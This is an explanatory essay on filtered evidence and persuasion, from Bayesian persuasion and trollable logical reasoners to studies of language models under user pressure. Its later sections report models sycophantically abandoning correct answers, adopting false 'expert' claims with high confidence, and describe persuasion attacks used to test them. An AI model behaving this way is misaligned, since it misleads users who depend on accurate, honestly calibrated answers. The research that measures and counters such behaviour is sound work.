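A speaker who controls neither the outcomes nor the questions can still choose which facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the box has enough features, he can always find another that favours a diamond, so it seems he can make you believe whatever he likes. Filtered evidence is true information selected in this way by someone with an interest in what you conclude.

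True but selected evidence can make a listener confident in a false conclusion. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Each head you see doubles the odds that it favours heads. If it favours tails, 30 tosses will still give about ten heads. A speaker who reports only those ten never lies, but a listener who treats them as unselected tosses ends up with odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

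### Updating on what the speaker chose to say

The Bayesian answer is to update on the fact that the speaker told you X, and not only on X. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody tosses this coin ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. What you should conclude depends on how he decided which tosses to report:

| Speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
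|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 89% |
| Report three heads chosen at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, his silence about the other seven tosses means they were all tails. Under the middle rule, you learn only that at least three tosses were heads. That is almost certain if the coin favours heads, but it still has a 70% chance of happening if the coin favours tails.

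Many people reason this way without training. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) asked participants to judge whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, was above or below 5 inches. A contestant with a known interest in one answer showed them one stick. If he wants them to say "above" and shows a 6-inch stick, that stick taken alone supports his answer. But if he chose the longest stick, the other four must be shorter. When all lengths are equally likely, the expected average of the five is then only about 4 inches.

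Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence backfired with this group. After seeing it, their average belief in the contestant's answer was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence had no effect on them.

Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome argument. If you already know the best arguments on your own side, you learn nothing new when an opponent leaves them out, and the blue stamp is still evidence. He recommends suspicion when you first hear about a subject from only one side.

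### A calibrated judge who is easy to steer

A listener who knows the speaker's rule and updates on it correctly will be calibrated, but the speaker may still get what he wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible.

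The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to run. The judge knows the design, and the law requires him to report the full result. His best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| Result points to | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's probability of guilt | Verdict |
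|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 300 | 300 | 50% | Convict |
| Innocence | 0 | 400 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If the investigation had always revealed whether a defendant was guilty, she would have convicted only 30%.

Her calibration error is zero, since exactly half of the defendants she gives a 50% chance of guilt are guilty. Yet the investigation hasn't helped her. She reaches the right verdict in 700 cases, as many as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

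The prosecutor's power over the judge's beliefs is limited, because her probabilities of guilt must average out to the 30% she started with. Here, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, since for any set of beliefs with the right average, there is an investigation that produces it. If the judge demanded 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases, since 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

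If a listener models the speaker correctly, a similar limit protects her from being talked out of the truth. When a statement is true, each message multiplies her odds against it by a factor that averages at most 1. The chance that the messages ever multiply those odds by 1,024 is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. This limit did not apply to the naive listener in the coin example, because she misunderstood how the speaker chose his reports.

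The judge's calibration also depends on knowing how the tests were designed. Suppose she thinks they wrongly point to guilt for only 10% of innocent defendants, when they actually do so for three in seven. She will then put the chance of guilt at 81% for each of the 600 defendants whose tests point to guilt, but only 300 of them are guilty. Her calibration error rises from zero to about 186.

The prosecutor also needs information about how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a version in which the judge knows the rate and the prosecutor doesn't. If only 20% of defendants are guilty and he uses the design for 30%, a result that points to guilt raises the judge's probability of guilt to just 37%, so she never convicts.

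### How to troll a mathematician

The judge can work out everything that follows from a test result. In mathematics no listener can do that, since any set of axioms has consequences that nobody has derived yet. A speaker can exploit this by choosing which consequences to prove.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) proves that a speaker can push a listener's beliefs up and down at will, and almost anywhere, by choosing which true statements to show her. Beliefs that can be moved this way are called trollable. The result applies if a computer program can calculate the listener's probabilities, those probabilities respect the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", and she gives no theorem (a statement provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic) probability zero. Each time she sees a proof, she updates on the proved statement by Bayes' rule.

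Demski compares the trick to learning about the Banach-Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite sets. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd may become less confident in the axiom, although nobody has found anything wrong with it.

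The speaker can lower the listener's probability for a statement x by first finding a theorem z that the listener would consider at most 50% likely if x were true. Such a theorem always exists. If the listener gave every theorem more than 50%, she would give every refutable statement less than 50%, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable statements by calculating her probabilities. But logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements and always finish.

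The speaker then shows her a proof of "x implies z". This is true because z is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything. Suppose she starts with a probability of 50% for x, and would give z exactly 50% if x were true:

| Possibility | Before | After "x implies z" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, z true | 25% | 33% |
| x true, z false | 25% | 0% |
| x false | 50% | 67% |

The proof rules out the middle row, and the other two grow in proportion to fill the gap. The odds of x have fallen from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2. In general, the new odds are

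$$\frac{P(x \text{ and } z)}{P(\text{not } x)} \;=\; P(z \mid x)\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not } x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not } x)}.$$

Her updated beliefs still meet all the conditions, so the speaker can find another theorem and repeat the step. After ten steps, even odds on x have fallen to 1 to 1,024, a probability just under 0.1%. To raise the probability of x instead, he applies the same method to "not x". Demski credits this proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant, and extends it to a listener who updates on the fact that a statement is provable instead of on the statement itself.

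The listener makes no mistake by her own standards. Before the first proof, she thought there was a 25% chance that "x implies z" was false, in which case x would have been certain. Her expected probability for x after learning whether the implication was true was 0.75 × 33% + 0.25 × 100%, which is still 50%. But the speaker knew which implications were true and showed her only those that would lower her confidence in x.

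If x is a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, the speaker can move the listener's probability for x up and down forever, so her beliefs never converge. If x is a theorem, her belief settles once somebody proves x itself, but by then she may have been badly miscalibrated. A speaker could push her probability for each of 100 theorems down to 0.1%, one after another, and prove each theorem as soon as she has stated her probability. Her calibration error would be almost 100, which is the maximum for 100 forecasts.

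Predicting the speaker doesn't help the listener. In a second post from 2016, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski describes a speaker who goes through all the theorems in order and announces that x implies each of them. A listener who anticipates him might lose only 1% of her odds at each step, but 690 such steps have the same effect as ten halvings. Her odds fall toward zero, because otherwise she would be giving some positive probability to x and all the theorems of arithmetic together. Random sampling from her beliefs would then have some chance of generating a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, and no program can do that.

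She is safe if she proves the theorems herself before the speaker gets to them, as long as he doesn't influence the order of her proofs. But she could mislead herself in the same way through her own choice of what to prove next, and Demski considers this the more serious problem.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In both versions, the listener updates on what the speaker has proved and ignores why he chose to prove it. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the announcements themselves into account, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

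Eisenstat's listener imagines that nature announces true statements one at a time. It draws each one at random from a fixed distribution that gives every statement positive weight. If a draw contradicts the earlier announcements by the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", nature discards it and draws again. The listener's probability for x is the chance that x appears somewhere in the sequence. When she hears a statement, she updates on the fact that it came at that point in the sequence.

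Suppose x and "not x" each have a weight of 5%. As long as the announcements haven't settled whether x is true, the next one has at least a 5% chance of being x and at least a 5% chance of being "not x". Her probability for x therefore stays between 5% and 95% until x is settled, whatever else the speaker has proved.

The speaker can still move her within that range. Once she has heard "x implies z", an announcement that z is false would rule out x, so x becomes less likely. Suppose he shows her ten such implications, each with a different z, and every z and every "not z" has a weight of 1%. If we ignore all other statements, her probability for x falls from 50% to about 26%, whereas the halving trick would have taken it below 0.1%.

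Her beliefs also converge to a single set of probabilities that depends only on which statements nature eventually announces, not on their order. If those statements include every theorem, the final probabilities are fully consistent with the axioms.

But most statements have much weaker protection. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 100 statements can have a weight of 1% or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a later presentation by Demski, objected that a speaker can still push the probability of almost any other statement back and forth across nearly the whole range. These swings can be large, but convergence means they must eventually die down.

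The main drawback of this prior is that a listener who uses it learns no general patterns. Suppose she is told whether each of 10,000 digits of π is a 7, and 1,000 of them are. A calibrated forecaster would soon say about 10%. If Eisenstat's listener started at 50%, she would still say roughly 50% for the next digit, because she thinks each announcement comes from the same fixed distribution as before. She is hard to steer and her beliefs converge, but she isn't calibrated, since her calibration error on these digits would be about 4,000.

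### Why a listener can't consider every kind of speaker

An obvious improvement would be to let her consider many kinds of speaker and learn which one she is dealing with. Demski argued in 2020, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, that this can't work in full generality. A Bayesian listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

- She has a rich hypothesis space, which means that she gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a program could generate.
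- She trusts the speaker, so if he claims X, she is certain of X. He may select what he says, but he doesn't lie.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, which means that her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can calculate her beliefs.

His proof starts by assuming the first three. The listener must give some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is working through all the theorems of arithmetic. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 999, and each statement that fits is twice as likely under this hypothesis as under the alternatives. After 11 such statements, she thinks it 67% likely that he will eventually state every theorem. She believes whatever he says, so she must already give every theorem a probability of at least 67%, including those he won't reach for a million years. By minimal consistency, every refutable statement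 gets at most 33%. A program that calculated her beliefs could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable statements, which no program can do.

The speaker in this proof may follow a procedure so simple that the listener can predict each of his statements just before he makes it. Her difficulty is that she would have to believe today everything he will eventually say.

Demski calls the result a theorem or conjecture because he only sketches the proof. To the objection that nobody is perfectly honest, he replies that the listener only has to consider perfect honesty possible, because the argument then applies to what she would believe if the speaker were honest. Someone who insists that no observation is ever completely reliable can still avoid the conclusion. Demski finds this position unappealing but admits he has no strong argument against it.

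The other objection is that the proof depends on an example from logic, while real speakers talk about the physical world. Demski answers that he uses hardly any logic, only the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be likely. He adds that working out the consequences can be very hard even for much simpler speakers. In those cases a program could do the calculation, but it could take too long.

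A 2023 reply, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, offers a more practical case. In it, news sources belong to two camps, and each camp has some reliable sources that report only selected facts. A reader doesn't know which sources are reliable, and whichever camp persuades her will make its own sources seem believable and the other camp's unreliable. She therefore has to judge the facts and the sources together. With 40 sources, each either reliable or not, she has about a trillion combinations to consider.

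Eisenstat's listener avoids Demski's result because she considers only one kind of speaker, so the first condition doesn't hold. A listener could also avoid it by giving up strict Bayesian updating.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes the second route. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 70% means anyone may buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process proves theorems one by one. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient (polynomial-time) trader can exploit.

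A trader exploits the market if his possible losses have a limit but his possible gains don't. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, he has risked at most $50. From then on he makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day, so the reasoner behind these prices isn't a logical inductor.

Traders may react to prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make them switch suddenly from buying to selling. This restriction helps with statements that are true exactly when their own price is below 50 cents, and so behave like the contrarian. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance buying and selling. Continuous trading guarantees that a balancing price exists. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to build a logical inductor.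 They combine more and more traders into one large trader, and each day set prices at which it has nothing to gain.

No speaker can troll a logical inductor forever. Suppose a speaker could keep pushing the price of x below 30 cents and back above 70 cents. A trader could then buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 40 cents per cycle while never risking more than about 30 cents. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price of every statement must eventually settle. This holds for any order of proofs that a program can generate.

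A logical inductor also learns patterns, unlike Eisenstat's listener. If an efficient program produces an endless list of theorems, the probability it assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 100%, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. If 10% of the statements in a sequence are true and no efficient test finds a pattern in which ones, the probabilities approach 10%. This may be the case for "this digit of π is a 7" at extremely distant positions.

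Resistance to trolling and pattern learning are both guarantees about the limit. Neither bounds how many times or how far a speaker can swing a belief before it settles. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### When is a logical inductor calibrated?

Prices that converge could still be wrong on average, so calibration has to be proved separately. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several calibration theorems for sequences of statements that an efficient program can generate and that the axioms can prove or refute. The theorems use the price each statement has when its turn in the sequence comes.

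If infinitely many statements have prices between 70 and 80 cents, the share of them that are true either settles between 70% and 80% or keeps fluctuating. If it fluctuates, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

In the second case, a logical inductor may look badly miscalibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether an extremely distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't calculate these digits should give every statement 50%. But at the end of each cluster, that cluster makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the overall share of true statements is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. The average calibration error at those points is therefore at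 least about 0.4.

A stronger theorem covers weighted selections of statements. The weights must add up to infinity, and they may depend continuously on the prices so far, provided an efficient program can produce the rule for calculating them. For every such selection, the weighted average gap between price and truth either converges to zero or, if it doesn't converge, comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. This resembles multicalibration in the long run, with the weights acting as group functions, though without any rate.

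The gap is certain to shrink to zero if the reasoner gets good feedback, meaning that an efficient program can work out whether each selected statement was true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one. The theorem holds for any such selection, even if the share of true statements never converges.

A manipulative speaker would prefer the claims that are least likely to get this kind of feedback. If he keeps to claims that nobody can check until long after the listener has stated her probability, the stronger guarantee doesn't apply. He can then group the claims so that they are true or false together, as in the clusters, and leave a logical inductor with a large calibration error at most of the times when anyone measures it.

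## What happens to language models' stated confidence under user pressure?

A user can often get a wrong answer from a language model just by suggesting one, as in "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." A model that gives in can still be calibrated if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. In experiments it often doesn't, although the result depends partly on how the experimenters measure confidence.

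### Four readings of confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. A common measure of confidence, sequence likelihood, is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, its sequence likelihood is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "true", called P(True). If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the answer is right.

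In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared all four on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 195 trivia questions. After the user called each answer wrong and proposed a false alternative, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 44%.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
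| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The model's calibration got much worse as measured by likelihood, but better as measured by stated percentage. The stated percentages were still far too low both times, averaging 28% when 59% of the answers were right and 10% when 44% were.

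Likelihood measures how predictable the wording is, and an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to predict. When the user only asked the model to answer again, likelihood rose by 0.14 on average, although accuracy fell slightly. P(True) barely changed in that case, but it fell by 0.85 when a false alternative turned a right answer wrong. Tran found different patterns in four other models, though the measures disagreed there too.

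A model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between showing the answer to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings generally predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. The median advantage on the ranking measure was 0.13 for ratings on a ten-step scale, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. When Kumaran removed what the ratings had in common with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but hardly predicted correctness.

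### One persuasive message

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* measures expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, separately at each turn. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and NQ (questions people typed into Google). They then replied with a message drawn at random from a set of persuasive scripts. For the answers before and after that message, they compared accuracy with sequence likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer.

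The table gives the ECE in per cent at the first and second turns. The last two columns are for probes that the researchers trained to correct the problem.

| Questions | Sequence likelihood | Probe trained on all turns together | Probe trained turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4 → 26.4 | 6.6 → 21.3 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| SciQ | 7.3 → 21.6 | 5.8 → 16.3 | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| NQ | 24.1 → 35.0 | 6.9 → 11.9 | 5.2 → 6.1 |

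A single message raised the error of the likelihoods by about 20, 14 and 11 points (the paper's text gives the last figure as 10.3), and the model became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

The paper also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the error of the model's stated percentages rose from 44% to 58%. Tran saw it fall from 50% to 38% with the same model and question collection. The two experiments used different persuasive messages and graded the answers differently, so either result may depend on such details. The error for sequence likelihood clearly increased in both experiments.

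The turn-by-turn probe, called MTCal, reads the model's internal activity without changing the model. To train it, the researchers sort the answers from each turn into bins of similar likelihood and use each bin's accuracy as the target. Suppose 85 of 100 first-turn answers with likelihoods between 80% and 90% are right, but only 55 of 100 second-turn answers in the same range are. The probe then learns to report about 85% for the first bin and 55% for the second. Unlike a probe trained on all turns together, MTCal treats each turn as a separate group in the multicalibration sense.

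MTCal kept the error below 10% at both turns for all three models in the main comparison, and it did almost as well on SciQ and NQ when trained only on TriviaQA. But the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and the persuasive messages were scripted. A harder test would include a user who sees the probe's output and searches for messages that make it inaccurate. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

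### How much should a contradiction count?

When someone disagrees with a calibrated assistant, it has to lower its confidence by an amount that depends on how reliable the other party is. To measure this, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London stated the other party's reliability in the prompt (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same latitude or the other one. The second model was fictional, so they could vary its advice freely.

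Suppose Gemma is 80% confident, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 63\%.$$

In the experiment, contradictions moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would. In this example, its confidence would drop 43 points instead of 17, to about 37%, and the model would change its answer. Agreement moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule would, which is nearly the right amount.

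Advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing on a question with two options. Yet the model usually adopted it when its initial confidence was below 77%.

Those figures come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When the answer stayed visible, the model changed its answer after 39% of contradictions instead of 85%. Showing the model its first answer also made it overconfident. Without any advice, its confidence was 0.21 too high on average when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift, which comes from the model's own earlier outputs, from sycophancy, which is deference to the user's beliefs.

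In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer is visible, so the two errors partly cancel. Gemma was overconfident by only 0.09 when its first answer was visible and was contradicted. A user can prevent this cancellation by stating the wrong answer in the first message, before the model has answered.

### False experts

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni tested 22 models this way. They asked each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once on its own and once with a supposed expert's assurance that a particular wrong option was correct. For medical questions, the supposed expert was an experienced physician. The last two columns of the table show how the assurance changed the average probability of each option.

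| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with claim | Chose claimed option | Right option | Claimed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | about 0 | about 0 |

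GPT-4 averaged 95% confidence in the wrong answers it adopted from the false expert and 87% in its own correct answers. Because none of the adopted answers was correct, the entire 95% counts as calibration error.

The newer models in the table hardly changed under pressure, but they were less stable when questions came without a list of possible answers. On 100 difficult science questions with free-form answers, GPT-4.1 adopted the false claim 27% of the time and GPT-5 14% of the time.

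### Eight challenges in a row

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* tested how well nine reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, kept to right answers under repeated challenges. After each right answer, the researchers sent eight challenges in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" and insults to claims that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine models were steadier than GPT-4o on a score that penalises early failures most. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer in 98.9% of the later turns, compared with 91.5% for GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges but was right in only 86.3% of the later turns.

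The paper sorts the failures into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Trigger | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Simple doubt or disagreement | 338 |
| Social conformity | Experts, majorities or false agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment or rudeness | 278 |
| Reasoning fatigue | None in particular; answers waver or fail late | 239 |
| Suggestion hijacking | The user suggests a wrong answer | 155 |

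Suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective of the eight messages against every model. It looks harmless in this list because it was the only message counted towards its row, while two or three counted towards each of the other rows with a trigger. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective message overall. In PARROT, by contrast, the false expert also named an answer.

Confidence barely predicted which answers were right, scoring only 0.54 on the ranking measure. The researchers measured it as the likelihood of the final sentence, "The correct answer: X". Less confident right answers did change more often when challenged. The least confident third changed in 8.8% of challenges, compared with about 4% to 5% for the most confident ones.

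The paper attributes the high confidence, 96% on average, to the long reasoning, but the measure itself also raises the figures. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the final sentence's five parts, four of which are always the same. If those four are certain and the model gives its chosen option a probability of 50%, the measured confidence is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. The lowest confidence in the data, 78%, would correspond to about 29% for the option itself, close to the 25% of a random guess among four. This doesn't explain the poor ranking score, because taking a fifth root doesn't change the order of the answers.

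Multiple-choice questions also leave out the gradual concessions that people make in conversation. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested 17 models in free-form, five-turn conversations. In debates, the user kept disagreeing with a position that the researchers had assigned to the model. Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 turns on average, and the 72-billion-parameter version held it for 4.90. Models gave way sooner when the user's question rested on a false assumption that the user went on to defend. The best model on this test, DeepSeek-r1, held out for 3.21 turns. The debate scores measure whether a model follows its instructions, since the debates have no right answer. The false-assumption scores are more informative about accuracy, but neither test records confidence.

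### Guessing without pressure

The models in these pressure tests are older than the best ones of late 2026. For those newer models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has published a different measure, which is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

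No user disputes the model's answers in this test, so the figures don't show whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They don't measure calibration either, because a model that guesses often could still be calibrated if it gave its guesses suitably low confidence.

### Why do models give way?

One suspected cause is training on human approval. Developers train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Çelebi and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 such choices, in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen.

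This training can make a model more or less deferential, so it doesn't fully explain why models give way under pressure. In the debates run by Hong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position after the first objection 94% of the time before it was tuned as an assistant, and 45% of the time afterwards. But for the largest Qwen model, the rate rose from 89% to 100%. Çelebi and colleagues also found that the later stages of training made two small Qwen3.5 models more resistant. The larger of the two adopted false claims 27 percentage points less often. Neither comparison isolates the stage of training that makes the difference.

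Models may also treat a user's claim as evidence. This is reasonable in itself, since people who correct an assistant are often right, but models can give the claim more weight than much better evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 open models which of four confidence levels the US National Climate Assessment assigned to particular claims. In the pressure tests, the user always argued for a level far from the correct one.

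Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right confidence level 53% of the time. When the user said that leading climate scientists favoured another level, this fell to 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding a summary of the evidence raised accuracy to 38%. Adding the research gaps and the authors' description of their own confidence raised it to only 59%, even though the prompt then almost stated the answer. In some Llama and Gemma models, adding only the research gaps to the evidence made them more likely to side with the user, so an honest account of uncertainty can make a model easier to mislead.

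Ignorance explains only some of these failures. Hong and colleagues took cases in which models had accepted a false assumption and asked the models directly whether it was true. The models said it was false in 51% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model.

It is less clear whether models give way more when they are unsure. Çelebi and colleagues found the most deference in subjects where the models seemed to know least. But in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on medical questions, and all ten were easier to sway on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnoses. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question always provides another answer to switch to.

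### Why not ignore the user?

An assistant that ignored every objection would be immune to all these attacks, but it would also keep every mistake that a user could have corrected. In Tran's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly, or 59.5%. Tran then continued each conversation in several different ways:

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
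|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

A bare objection destroyed far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Naming the right answer corrected most of the 81 errors, with or without an objection. (Most of the 15 right answers lost in the fifth row are artefacts of the automatic scoring.)

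Suppose a share q of users state the right answer, the rest state a wrong one, and none of them say that the model is wrong. On these figures, the model's accuracy will be 83% × q + 21.5% × (1 − q), which is higher than the original 59.5% if more than about 62% of users are right. If users also say that the model is wrong, the break-even point falls to about 38%, because the model then resists false answers better. An adversary exploits the trust that honest users have earned, since both can say "I think it's X" in the same words.

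The model rarely corrected these errors without help. It still got 81 questions wrong when asked again. Repeating those questions up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking them in a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model decline to answer, it declined 94% of the questions it had gotten wrong, but also 62% of the ones it had gotten right.

### Remedies

The simplest remedies change the prompt. When Hong and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B argue as a third person called Andrew, it held its debate position for 4.56 turns instead of 2.44. The same prompt did not consistently help when the user defended a false assumption.

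EMSNow's *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure* suggests periodically summarising long conversations without recording who said what. This should reduce the overconfidence Gemma showed when it could see its own answer. But after a contradiction, Gemma changed its answer more than twice as often when that answer was hidden, so a neutral summary might make an assistant more likely to give in when users contradict it.

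Another idea is to write the model's confidence into the conversation so that later answers can take it into account. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, this helped Llama-3.1-8B more than a warning to be careful with user feedback, but it didn't help the reasoning models tested. Their accuracy was 98.5% without confidence scores, 98.3% with them, and 98.9% with random scores. Differences this small, so close to 100%, are weak evidence that random scores are better, but they don't support using the measured scores.

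ConfChat, which comes from the same paper as MTCal, uses the probe while the model generates its answer. It scores each candidate token by combining the token's probability with the probe's confidence. From the second turn on, it adds the first-turn scores to the new ones. Suppose the first-turn scores are 0.8 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney, and after the user insists on Sydney the new scores are 0.4 and 0.7. Canberra still has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.0. In the experiments, this method kept Llama's accuracy relatively stable over several turns of persuasion.

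The same rule can also preserve a wrong answer. If the model first scores Sydney 0.7 and Canberra 0.4, and a user's correction changes those scores to 0.4 and 0.6, Sydney still has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. ConfChat favours the first answer, which helps only if that answer is more likely to be right than the user.

Training can address both errors if it includes users who are right as well as users who are wrong. If every objection in the training data were mistaken, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried to reduce both errors in *Teaching models to balance resisting and accepting persuasion* (2025). To stay calibrated, a model would also have to learn how much to change its confidence, which depends on how often users who make such objections are right. A model that learns this rate from ordinary users will give too much weight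 to a manipulative user's objections.

An assistant can rely less on the user's word if it looks for its own evidence. Tran added one sentence from a relevant document to conversations in which four models had stuck to a wrong answer. The models corrected 67% to 76% of the errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. In some tests, adding a sentence without the right answer also made up to 70% of previously right answers wrong. Filtering out such sentences reduced this harm, but the filter needed access to the right answer. With a filter that lacked this access, the models corrected few errors.

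## Which guarantees carry over to an assistant in conversation?

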